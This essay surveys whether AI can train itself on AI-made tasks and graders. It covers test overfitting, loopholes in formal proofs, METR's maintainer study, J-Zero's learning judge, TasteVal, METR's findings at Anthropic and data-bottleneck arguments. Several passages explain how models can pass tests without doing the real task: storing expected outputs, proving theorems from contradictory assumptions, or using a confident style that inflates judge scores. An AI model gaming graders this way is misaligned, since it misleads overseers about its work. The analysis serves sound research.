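Executable tests are the standard grader for code because they take little compute and give the same result every time. But they check only the cases someone thought to include. If the task is to write a sorting function and the tests use three particular lists, a model can pass by storing the three sorted lists. A better grader generates random lists and checks that each output is in order and contains the same items as the input. This grader can mark any number of attempts without containing a solution.

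Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers write the tests in a pull request to check one specific change, so those tests may reject a correct solution that works differently. It adds that such flaws have recently become easier to detect.

Mathematics allows a more thorough check. A mathematician or an AI writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a proof checker such as Lean confirms that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. If the checker's small core program works correctly, a long proof that no person has read is as reliable as a short one. A proof checker would have exposed R-Zero's impossible question about *xⁿ* + 1, because a wrong answer has no valid proof, however many attempts agree on it.

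But a checker confirms only that a proof is valid for the theorem as written, which may differ from the one intended. In Lean's arithmetic of natural numbers, for instance, 0 − 1 equals 0, so a careless translation of "*n* − 1 is less than *n*" is false when *n* is 0. Other mistakes can make a hard theorem trivial. If an AI accidentally includes two contradictory assumptions when it translates a problem, the solver can prove anything from them and get full marks. The checker also doesn't test whether a theorem is worth proving.

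### Code that passes the tests but nobody would accept

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed argues that AI systems shut in a data centre won't be able to tell whether they are improving at a skill if they can't observe the real thing. As evidence, Reed says human maintainers of software projects would reject almost half of the code submissions that "AI auto-graders" accept.

The figure comes from a study by METR (2026). METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, from three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests, and 47 human patches that the projects had accepted in the past. They were not told whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

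They approved only 68 per cent of those human patches, so even expert judgement is inconsistent. METR allowed for this by dividing the AI models' approval rates by 0.68. Its figures work out roughly like this:

| | Share of all AI attempts |
|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 56% |
| Approved by a maintainer | 21% |
| Approved, after METR's adjustment | A little over 30% |

METR puts the adjusted gap at about 24 points. Some of the rejected patches were only untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the reported problem, although they had passed every test. The tests seldom failed good patches. METR had maintainers review failed patches for 27 problems, and they would have accepted a patch for only one problem.

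METR's study doesn't quite support Reed's conclusion. The grader was an ordinary set of tests written by human programmers, and people had already screened the benchmark for unfair tests. The study therefore shows how much human-written tests miss, but it didn't test whether an AI could judge the patches. An AI judge given the project's style guide might well have caught many of the untidy patches. METR also doesn't claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work, because each had only one attempt and no chance to respond to a review. The newest of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old.

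The result is still a problem for anyone who plans to train only on tests. A patch that passes the tests scores 1 whether or not a maintainer would accept it, so training does not favor the patches that maintainers would accept. METR found weak evidence that test scores were rising faster than maintainer approval, by about 10 points a year, but the difference shrank and lost statistical significance when METR counted only models that were the best of their time.

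### When neither teacher nor learner knows the subject

Software at least has maintainers who know what they want. In an online discussion of self-improving AI, one participant wrote that it was a major crux whether anyone can build a curriculum for a subject in which neither the builder nor the learner has significant experience. The participant accepted that setting up an environment is a narrow skill for someone who already has deep expertise. But without that expertise, a builder may not notice when the learner has found a method that works only because of some quirk in the environment. (Subjects with a simple and complete measure of success are an exception.)

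Another participant replied with the example of reading a textbook. A reader often notices a confusion they can't yet resolve. An AI could turn such a confusion into a task, train on it, and then understand enough to notice the next one. At each step, it needs enough expertise to choose and state the problem but not enough to solve it. Human students progress in much the same way. The first participant found this plausible, but noted that it would take a lot of computing if AI still needed far more practice than people do to learn a new skill.

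The textbook method works only if the AI can check its answers. A student of mechanics can compare a calculation with the answer at the back of the book, or check that energy is conserved. A student of negotiation who wonders why a concession failed can think of several convincing explanations, and may not be able to tell from the book which is right. Practising on such questions could make an AI more fluent at explaining negotiations with its own theory without improving how well it negotiates.

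In an extreme example from Reed, a future Claude 8 designs a new training method and tries to find out whether the method has made Claude 9 better at becoming president of the United States. It has a test of presidential skill, but it can't tell whether the test measures that skill. Reed argues more broadly that only real voters and customers can judge that. The difficulty is less extreme for most work, because an AI can learn a good deal from contracts, complaints and court records about what clients want. This gives it some basis for writing a rubric, but not for knowing which important criteria the rubric leaves out.

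### What a judging model can teach

For essays, plans, advice and much office work, no program can check the answer, so a language model has to judge it. Training then depends on the differences between the judge's scores. Suppose a model writes eight summaries of an insurance claim, and three miss an exclusion in the policy. If the judge misses it too, all eight may get 0.9, and because the scores don't differ, the model learns nothing about exclusions. If the three faulty summaries get 0.95 because they read more smoothly, training pushes the model towards the mistake.

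The judge only has to recognise which of two summaries is better. This is usually easier than writing a good one, so a solver can become better at the task than its judge. Improvement stops when the judge can't detect the solver's remaining mistakes.

*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily superficial features mislead AI judges. Nine models were given 150 pairs of answers in which the worse answer might seem better because of its length, formatting or tone. Without a rubric, the models chose the better answer in 36 to 54 per cent of cases, when guessing would get about 50 per cent. With a rubric, they chose it in 64 to 84 per cent. DeepSeek-V3.2 improved the most, from 36 to 75 per cent. The pairs were meant to be difficult, and newer models may do better, but the rubric's effect is large. However, someone has to know the subject well enough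 to write the rubric, which brings back the problem of who checks the answers.

Yu and colleagues also surveyed research on self-play and found it concentrated in areas with checkable answers. In 2026, some researchers tried to extend self-play to other areas.

### A judge that learns

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) adds a judge to the usual pair of models, a *challenger* and a *solver*. The challenger writes tasks that the solver does badly on, and the solver learns to write answers that the judge scores highly. The judge also trains after each round so that it can keep distinguishing good answers from better ones.

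The difficulty is finding something for the judge to learn from. If it trained on its own scores, it would only become more confident in its existing opinions. Chu and colleagues instead use pairs of answers where the way each was produced suggests which is better:

- **The solver's answer and the challenger's answer to the same task.** The solver's should be better, because it has practised answering and the challenger has practised only asking.
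- **An answer built from parts and an answer written in one go.** For the first, the challenger splits the task into smaller questions, the solver answers each one, and the challenger combines the results. This should beat the solver's ordinary answer.

Training then minimises

*loss = −log σ(J₁ − J₂)*, where *σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))*.

Here *J₁* is the judge's score for the supposedly better answer and *J₂* is its score for the other. The loss is 0.31 if *J₁* is one point higher than *J₂* and 1.31 if it is one point lower, and training adjusts the judge more strongly in the second case.

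Chu and colleagues reported these average scores for the smaller of their two main models, Qwen3-4B:

| | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| G-Zero (uses hints instead of a judge) | 47.4 | 10.9 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero with a fixed judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero with a learning judge | 54.4 | 20.8 |

R-Zero and G-Zero peaked after two rounds. J-Zero, whose judge also learns, improved through all ten rounds that Chu and colleagues ran. A version with a fixed judge kept up for three rounds and then levelled off, as one would expect if the solver had reached the limit of what the judge could distinguish. A larger model, Qwen3-8B, improved by similar amounts.

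However, most of the improvement didn't require training the judge further. The fixed judge produced 7.8 of the 9.5 points gained on checkable tasks and 6.8 of the 11.2 gained on open-ended ones. That judge was an existing 8-billion-parameter model that its developers had already trained to rate answers, using preferences collected with human help. So J-Zero's "zero data" doesn't count the data already used to train its judge, and R-Zero and G-Zero had no such judge.

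The judge's training labels were also unreliable at first. Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the answers in each pair. In the first round, the answer built from parts won only 21 per cent of the time, so nearly four-fifths of the labels were wrong, because the solver wasn't yet good enough at the smaller questions. From the fourth round, these answers won more than half the time, and later they won about 70 to 80 per cent of the time. The solver's advantage over the challenger fell from 88 to about 66 per cent as the tasks got harder.

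It is also unclear how much the open-ended answers improved. About two-thirds of the gain came from AlpacaEval, a benchmark that a language model grades. A solver trained for ten rounds to score well with one model may have learned habits that raise scores from language models in general, such as the confident tone and tidy formatting that misled Yu and colleagues' judges. Ratings from people who needed the advice or the plan would be much stronger evidence.

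### Better than any expert's

Even with a reliable judge, a company still needs a source of better examples. Forethought uses the term *human-quality ceiling* for roughly the best training data that a company can easily get from human experts or their existing work. A skilled undergraduate's worked solution is below this ceiling, and a future superintelligence's would be above it.

Below the ceiling, a company can improve its data by finding something better and copying it. It can filter out bad web pages, or replace casual workers with specialists. OpenAI, for example, reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its "Project Mercury". A company can also have an AI rebuild an existing program. The original serves as the grader, because anyone can run both versions and compare the results.

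If the task is to write a better program than any that exists, an existing program can't supply all the right answers, and someone has to decide what "better" means. An AI could produce a better example by spending far longer on a problem than usual, then train on the result until it can do equally well at normal speed. J-Zero does this on a small scale when it builds answers from parts. Those answers were poor at first, which shows that extra effort doesn't guarantee a better answer. On a large scale, the effort also uses computing that the company needs for experiments.

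Forethought expects this to slow progress without stopping it. Companies already go above the ceiling when they train on hard problems with checkable answers, because people can set and mark problems that they can't solve. Forethought also argues that the extra difficulty applies about equally to every later step. For example, if three successive improvements would have taken 12, 8 and 5.3 months, and working above the ceiling makes each one take 50 per cent longer, they take 18, 12 and 8 months, so progress is slower but still accelerates.

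The conclusion depends on the extra difficulty staying the same. If it grew with each step, so that the first improvement took 1.5 times as long, the second 2.25 times and the third about 3.4 times, all three would take 18 months and the acceleration would disappear. That could happen if work became harder to judge the further it went beyond what any person could do. J-Zero's judge kept pace for ten rounds, but its models were far below human level, so a stronger model could still check the labels.

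However, according to Forethought, training data in many areas has been close to the ceiling for some time. Forethought thinks it plausible that progress in those areas hasn't slowed. If so, the effect is probably small, which favours faster progress.

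## Could AI learn AI research from tasks that AI makes?

AI research should be better suited to training on AI-made tasks than almost any other job, because an AI company can test its models on real AI research every day. For example, an AI can test a proposed method for training small models faster by training one and timing the run.

### Research in a box

In the interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Greenblatt described several kinds of task that a lab could build from its own work. In the simplest, the model gets eight H100s (an Nvidia processor common in AI data centres) and a recipe for training a language model about the size of GPT-2, which is tiny by today's standards. The model has to change the recipe so that training reaches the same *loss*, or prediction error, in less time. A lab could set similar tasks with models that classify images or generate video.

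Scores on these tasks reflect partial progress. A bug-fixing task stops being useful once every attempt succeeds. But suppose four attempts to improve a training recipe cut the time it takes by 2, 5, 5 and 12 per cent. The average is 6, so under the simple weighting described earlier they get −4, −1, −1 and +6. Training favours the last attempt even though all four succeeded. Greenblatt adds that improvements in machine learning usually stack, so a model can keep building on what it has found.

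Such tasks also stay useful for a long time. For example, Anthropic tests each new model by asking it to make some training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the original speed in May 2025, and that Mythos Preview reached about 52 times the original speed in April 2026. The test could still be used to compare models after this seventeenfold improvement.

Luck is a bigger problem here than in bug-fixing, because training the same recipe twice gives slightly different results. Suppose this random variation has a standard deviation of 1 per cent of the training time. If 64 attempts make changes that do nothing, the luckiest will look about 2.3 per cent faster, and training will reinforce whatever it did. The lab can repeat each run with different random starting values, but averaging four runs only halves the standard deviation and takes four times the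 computing.

Greenblatt would add short rounds of extra training on much larger models, since a GPT-2-sized model lacks many of the abilities that researchers now want to improve. He would also turn past experiments into tasks. For example, an AI working for the lab might try a new way of mixing code and ordinary text in the training data. Once the lab knows, weeks later, whether the method worked, it can restore the files as they were before the experiment, ask a model to find a good mixture, and compare the model's choice with the known result.

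The supply of these records grows with the research. In the essay announcing his change of view, Patel cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude led more than 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February.

An AI also has less to invent when it makes boxed research tasks than when it makes legal or medical ones. It can vary the type of model, the data, the starting recipe and the amount of computing power while keeping almost the same grader, which measures error on data the trained model hasn't seen.

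### Decisions about the largest runs

Greenblatt thinks decisions about the largest training runs are hard to check because a lab gets only a few tries at full scale, whereas it can train thousands of GPT-2-sized models. Before each full-scale run, someone has to choose which small improvements and settings to use without having seen them work together at that size. The result reflects all these choices at once, so even a successful run is poor evidence about any one of them.

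Greenblatt sees several ways around this. Researchers can get better at predicting large results from small ones, and a lab can shrink its largest runs so that it can do more of them. He thinks companies already shrink their largest runs, partly because some big ones disappointed them, including the one that produced OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Smaller runs let the lab learn faster but leave it with a weaker model than it might have had.

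A lab could also turn part of the problem into a self-contained task. It could show a model the results of many small training runs, ask it to predict the loss of a run a hundred times larger, and score the prediction against the actual loss from a large run the lab has already finished. The number of finished large runs would still limit how many of these tasks the lab could make.

Patel doubted that boxed tasks would teach a model to come up with new ways of thinking. His example was *scaling laws*, the formulas that predict how a model's error falls as it is trained with more computing power. A reward for speeding up a tiny model gives an AI no reason to look for such a formula, because the formula is useful only when somebody trains a much larger model. Greenblatt replied that machine learning needs fewer deep ideas than mathematics. He thinks the main thing AIs lack is researchers' intuition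 for details, such as which settings to try. He said that training a model to reason step by step might have given interesting results as early as GPT-3 if researchers had got the details right and run it at a large enough scale. If he is right, boxed tasks can teach much of what is missing, because small experiments reveal such details. He expects the skill's transfer to real AI research to be "pretty good, but not amazing".

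### How well models do research that someone else has set

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models choose experiments and draw conclusions from them. It uses eight open-ended problems in AI research, written by Jaffe and Sherburn, such as selecting text for training or adjusting an existing model. The model under test only describes experiments. A second AI, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on one H100 and reports the results. An attempt ends after 40 hours of processor time or five days, whichever comes first.

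Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, who used the same coding AI and had the same budget. They compared each model with the best human attempt. A *compute multiplier* of 2 means that the model reached a given result with half the computing.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Each attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The multiplier of the leading models had doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Models were reaching expert results much sooner, but the quality of their final results, ignoring how much computing they took, had doubled only every 14.6 months throughout.

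The models showed little originality. An AI classifier examined 540 of their final submissions and found none with a component new to the literature. It didn't find one in the experts' submissions either. About 72 per cent of those combined known parts, 20 per cent tuned a known recipe, and 8 per cent modified a part. One H100 and 40 hours may be too little for anyone to invent much.

A clearer weakness was judging evidence. The strongest human experts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance. A model with this habit would also build research tasks poorly, since it might write graders that reward luck.

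People supplied every problem in TasteVal, so it measures how well models do research rather than how well they make tasks. One variation comes closer to measuring the latter, because it required models to make a test that stands in for a hidden goal, which is a large part of making a grader. For four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the data used to check progress. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, neither fall is statistically significant. Both models made their own tests in almost every attempt, and Opus 5.0 at least went about it more sensibly. It often looked for public data like the data it expected to face. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and the resulting tests often predicted the real score badly.

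TasteVal's costs also give a rough idea of when AI-made research tasks would matter. People spent about 30 hours designing each problem, so 1,000 problems would take 30,000 hours, or about 15 people working for a year. At the $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn allowed for their experts, that is about $3.6 million. Training on those tasks would cost far more, about $18 million for a single pass with 64 rollouts per task at $282 each. A lab could therefore afford human designers for a first set of large research tasks. It would need AI designers if it wanted tens of thousands of smaller ones, or if its models outgrew each set within weeks.

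### Research without a score to raise

Agents did much worse in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which tested them on questions that no program could grade. The researchers took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 to spend on Anthropic's models, extra money for processors, and web access. The original papers' authors then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

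They gave the papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed research directions much like the authors' own. But they tested their ideas on small datasets that they had picked by hand or made up, then presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

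In TasteVal, the same model had a compute multiplier of 0.84, so on problems with a score it was nearly as efficient as the best human expert. The two studies used different software around the model, and Kirgis and colleagues examined only two papers, whose reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Even so, there is a large contrast between how well Opus 4.8 raised scores and how poorly it decided what would count as an answer.

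This study also tested agents on doing research rather than making tasks, but making tasks requires several of the skills they lacked. Whoever builds a research environment has to choose data that can answer the question and recognise when a result is meaningless. If Opus 4.8 had built environments the way it designed these experiments, it might have produced thousands of neat tasks that use toy datasets.

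The AI reviewers did better than the AI researchers. Kirgis and colleagues told the research agents to get regular feedback from other AI systems. Over dozens of rounds, these reviewers never recommended accepting a paper, and they raised many of the faults that the human authors later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A lab could use such reviewers as graders and train a model to fix the faults rather than add caveats. But if the reviewers only accept or reject, and reject everything, the model learns nothing. The reviewers would have to grade on a finer scale and recognise good research as well as bad.

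Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. Both models are now out of date. Opus 5.5's multiplier in TasteVal was almost three times that of Opus 4.8, but nobody knows yet whether Opus 5.5's judgement on open questions has improved as much. *rTaste* (2026) describes another evaluation of this kind of judgement, in which agents read a paper and then choose what to test.

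### What METR found at Anthropic

A company's overall pace shows whether AI helps with real research, which neither experiment could measure. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They compared its growth since October 2025 with its earlier growth:

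| Analysis | Recent growth relative to earlier growth |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Greenblatt had expected AI to speed progress up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

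Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help its competitors.

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing used for training didn't explain the acceleration. But a lab also uses computing to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula of Greenblatt's, in which *L* is research labour and *C* is the computing available for experiments:

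*software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45*.

Suppose software progress has become 2.5 times as fast. *L* must have risen 5.3-fold if *C* hasn't changed, but only 2.5-fold if *C* has grown in proportion to it. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers speed up has good reason to give them more computing power, and that accounting for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives a higher estimate for labour. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment. She assumes that labour and computing matter about equally, so labour must rise by the square of the increase in software progress. If that progress is two to three times as fast, researchers must be getting four to nine times as much done. Cotra raises this to roughly ten because good ideas become harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally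 estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times. Output measures can easily overstate AI's contribution, though. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

METR's assessment covers all of Anthropic's research, including the making of training environments, but the public figures don't separate that work from the rest. Anthropic could have doubled its pace by having AI write experiment code while people still designed every task. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR also said publicly that no shortage of data or computing was holding Anthropic back. Human suppliers were presumably still selling environments to Anthropic at the time, so the lack of a shortage doesn't show whether AI could replace them.

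According to METR, AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, but Anthropic's researchers described signs that this could change soon. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says Anthropic's July models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for risks from automated R&D.

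### From mathematics to AI research

In his November essay, Patel puts more weight on progress in mathematics than on any of these measurements. He writes that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 but could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. By autumn 2026, he says, OpenAI's models had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, in 88 hours. He argues that something similar will happen in AI research, possibly within a couple of months.

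Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who accepts that AI can prove theorems but sees little evidence that it can ask powerful questions or found new fields. He answers that this matters less in AI research. Mathematicians care about a difficult conjecture mainly because working on it might lead to new concepts, while an AI lab can use any trick that makes training cheaper, even if nobody understands why it works. So a machine that works through thousands of well-defined problems is more useful to a lab than to a mathematics department.

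Patel's main example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. Many people had already worked on *attention*, its central component. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks somebody could have put the pieces together two years earlier. If so, persistence and wide reading might have been enough, and AI has plenty of both. But we know which pieces belonged together only in hindsight. A researcher in 2015 would have had many other plausible combinations to try, and how soon a machine would have found the right one depends on the time and computing power needed to test them.

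Mathematics and AI research differ most in how hard it is to check results. A proof checker can test a proof on an ordinary computer, and a valid proof stays valid. A training experiment can take hours on an expensive processor, its result varies slightly from run to run, and the result may not hold for a larger model. But Greenblatt points out that a mathematician often can't tell how close a proof is to success, whereas a researcher trying to halve training time can see when they are halfway there. TasteVal also gives Patel some support, because most submissions in the better attempts combined existing techniques, which is the kind of work he expects AI to do well.

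The analogy is weaker for making tasks. Mathematicians posed the Millennium Prize problems long before AI solved one, so AI's success shows that it can answer hard questions that people consider worth asking. Ord's doubt about AI asking questions is close to a doubt about AI setting tasks. That doubt applies only partly to AI research, because "reach this loss with less computing" remains a worthwhile question for almost any model and dataset, but it still applies when researchers want an ability that nobody can yet measure.

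### The objections Patel answered

On 24 November, Patel replied to his critics. One reader said AI performed much worse in their own work and asked whether Patel had a real job in which he used it. Patel agreed that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. He claims only that it will get very good at AI research first, and that this research will then produce more general systems.

In reply to Cindy Wu's objection about finding measures that a model can't exploit, Patel suggested two tests. One would measure how fast a model masters a video game it has never seen. The other would check whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. Both would test broad ability, but the first needs a constant supply of unfamiliar games. SPADE's model could write games, although it improved mainly on puzzles similar to its own. The second test would work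 only a few times, because a lab that keeps adjusting its methods until the model finds general relativity has in effect trained for that answer.

Patel cited results from his experiment with Jerry Han when his colleague Max Farrens pressed him on where the data would come from. In that experiment, better data explained more of the progress in early training between 2019 and 2026 than better architectures did, and most of the improvement came from better filtering and synthetic text. AI researchers can do that work without being experts in anything else. This supports Greenblatt's side of their argument about human experts, but only for early training on text. Wu's objection also covers the tasks and graders used in reinforcement learning, which Patel and Han didn't test when they compared text collections.

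### The paradigm tax

Even if AI learns today's research methods, it will also have to learn the methods that replace them. Forethought calls this burden the *paradigm tax*.

Its argument begins when a company would make as much progress with only AI researchers as with only human ones. By then the AIs will probably be faster, more numerous and better read than people, but they will still need far more examples to learn something new. They understand the transformer well because people have written millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs about it. No such material will exist for its successor when the AIs invent it. The AIs may therefore match human researchers on existing techniques but fall behind on the ones they invent themselves.

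An AI could write a paper about each new technique and add it to the next model's training data. Forethought replies that a few papers can't replace millions of varied examples, and that models often learn less from purely synthetic text than from a mixture that includes human writing. An AI company would have to generate a whole literature, find a way for models to learn from fewer examples, or avoid some promising techniques because they are too unfamiliar, and each of these would slow it down.

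Boxed tasks are a natural way for an AI to make up for some of the missing human literature on new techniques. It doesn't need a human tutorial to practise with a new architecture, because it can change the design, train a small model and see what happens. Such practice teaches what works more directly than why. We can't estimate from TasteVal how many tasks this would take, because nearly all the models' submissions there drew on techniques with a large human literature.

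### When a handicap stops the acceleration

Forethought makes the same claim about the paradigm tax as about the human-quality ceiling: it lengthens every step by about the same proportion, so progress still accelerates. That holds only if the proportion stays fixed. Extending the earlier example to a fourth step shows how much depends on the way the handicap changes:

| Handicap | Length of the first four steps (months) | Total |
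|---|---|---|
| None | 12, 8, 5.3, 3.6 | 29 |
| Steps 50% longer | 18, 12, 8, 5.3 | 43 |
| 50% at first, then 25%, 10% and 0% | 18, 10, 5.9, 3.6 | 37 |
| 1.5 times as long at first, with that multiple rising by 20% per step | 18, 14.4, 11.5, 9.2 | 53 |
| The same, rising by 50% per step | 18, 18, 18, 18 | 72 |
| The same, rising by 60% per step | 18, 19.2, 20.5, 21.8 | 80 |

If each step would otherwise take a fraction *r* of the time of the one before, and the multiple grows by a factor *g* per step, then each step takes *r* × *g* times as long as the last. Progress accelerates only while *r* × *g* is below 1. Here *r* is two-thirds, so *g* has to stay below 1.5. That limit is high only because the example starts with very strong acceleration. If the steps would have taken 12, 11 and 10.1 months, a multiple that grew by just over 9 per cent per step would cancel the acceleration.

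The handicap could grow or shrink over time. When the first new technique arrives, the programming languages and other methods are still familiar, so existing human writing helps with most of the job. After several rounds, the languages, methods and architecture may all be new, and the handicap could grow. Forethought expects it to shrink in the long run. Once AI learns well enough to master a technique without a human literature, the company does not face the handicap again, as in the table's third row. Forethought would be surprised if the total length doubled, and only the table's last two rows show more than a doubling.

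Forethought also says that a shortage of computing power could plausibly prevent the explosion. Some improvements show their full value only in training runs too large for a nearly fixed supply of computing power. Tasks made by AI wouldn't ease that shortage, and they would use some of the same supply.

### The odds before 2029

In a conversation that Patel published on 27 November 2026, Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at around 20 per cent, and Daniel Kokotajlo put it at more than 50 per cent. Erdil said "maybe" 10 to 20 per cent over the next three years.

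Erdil's main doubt is whether the feedback loop would continue through many orders of magnitude without more computing power or human data, and he doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence that it would. His median date for full automation is 2040. That estimate is compatible with quite capable AI task-makers, because a lab could succeed at making its own research tasks and the loop could still stop.

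Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027. After that, he expects limitations such as the need for huge amounts of data to "melt away relatively quickly". On this view, self-made tasks don't have to supply practice for every later skill, only enough for AI researchers to build a system that learns from much less data.

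## What can only be learned from the economy itself?

Reed objects that even a learner as efficient as the one Kokotajlo expects can't learn from data that doesn't exist. If that is right, a data centre could produce such a learner and still have no way to teach it most occupations.

Reed starts from the claim that nobody gets good at much without practice. He points to models that could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but kept losing at tic-tac-toe. He takes this unevenness as a sign that models become good at whatever developers let them practise, and he sees no reason why automating AI research would end the unevenness.

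The internet has plenty of description, advice and commentary about most kinds of work, but few records of the steps involved in doing it. Claude can write compellingly about the card game Dominion, Reed says, but isn't great at playing it. He compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Code is the main exception, because the text of a program is the work itself. Reed guesses that if the internet had never existed, progress in models' coding would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. Even ten billion hours is five million people working for a year. He thinks most other kinds of work are now where coding would be without the internet.

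A lab could try to fill the gap with simulations, but a simulation can include only what its makers know or can guess. Reed concludes that the missing data has to come from deployment, which takes time however fast the AI thinks. A lab could instead recreate parts of the economy, for example by building factories and paying the workers to wear cameras, but he expects that to be slow and expensive too.

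The weak point in this argument is that "the data doesn't exist" can describe several different situations. A chef knows how to judge a sauce, but nobody has recorded how. Even diners don't know what they will order from a menu that no restaurant has offered. And once AI runs many kitchens, records from before then may be misleading. A lab can buy at least some of the chef's knowledge, but it can learn what diners will order only by offering the menu, and it has to keep learning this for as long as kitchens keep changing.

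### Knowledge that nobody has collected

The economist Friedrich Hayek thought that an economy depends heavily on unrecorded knowledge. His *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) contrasts scientific knowledge, which a panel of experts can gather, with knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as that of a shipper who makes a living by filling the empty holds of tramp steamers. He argued that statistics can't convey this second kind of knowledge because they lump together things whose differences in location or quality may be decisive. In a 1968 lecture, translated as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), he added that people have many skills they couldn't describe in detail to a government agency.

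A camera can record some of what a worker can't describe. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the news site Transformer, reports Reed's doubts about an ambitious version of this idea, in which every employee of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, would wear a camera, narrate the job and answer the AI's questions. Reed suspects that a lab would need months of recordings to begin, that its first attempt would fail, and that learning to use the new kind of data would take longer still. He expects such problems to add several years to the process. Tom Davidson of Forethought is more optimistic about the shortage of data in general, and told the site that "the market economy will find a way". AI companies' spending on outside data had already reached billions of dollars a year.

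Recordings also need a lot of preparation to be useful. Transformer judges that raw footage of experts at work is probably too unstructured for current training methods. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for several leading labs, said that a shortage of human expertise severely limits production. His company needs people skilled at attacking AI systems, and there are only so many to hire. Forethought, however, expects an AI that learns as efficiently as a person to cope with messy data, which a lab could gather in a few months.

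Even if Reed is right about one company, the delay needn't grow with the number of occupations. If each round of recording, training and testing takes six months, a job that needs four rounds would take two years. A lab with enough money could start on 500 occupations at once, which would cost about 500 times as much but take little longer.

It would also need the consent of 500 sets of employers. Reed thinks that the owners of such data have far more power than they realise, and a firm has good reason to hesitate before selling recordings that could help a lab replace it. Getting the missing records is therefore mainly a matter of money, skilled labour and bargaining, which could slow a lab down a great deal but don't make the knowledge impossible to get.

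### What customers will choose

Reed makes a stronger claim about markets. He suspects that even an arbitrarily intelligent simulator couldn't generate some of the necessary data, because that data doesn't exist until people buy, refuse, vote or bargain. He calls this "basically a Hayekian point", and in a footnote he passes on a suggestion that Ludwig von Mises, another Austrian economist, made it first. But the two made different arguments, and Hayek's supports Reed much better.

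Mises (1920), in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, asked how a state that owned every factory, mine and railway could decide what to do with them. A new railway, for example, would make transport cheaper, but building it would use labour, iron, coal and machines that have other uses. In a market economy, a builder can add up the costs in money and compare them with the savings. Mises argued that this calculation is possible only because owners buy and sell such things, which gives them prices. If the state owns them all, nobody trades them, and the planners have no common unit for comparing a tonne of iron with a week of labour.

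This argument applies even if planners know what people want. Mises allowed that they "may know exactly what goods are most urgently needed", but they lack a way to find the cheapest means of producing them. Joseph Salerno stresses the same point in *Why a Socialist Economy is "Impossible"*, a postscript to the essay, and presents the missing calculation as a deeper problem than the loss of decentralised knowledge.

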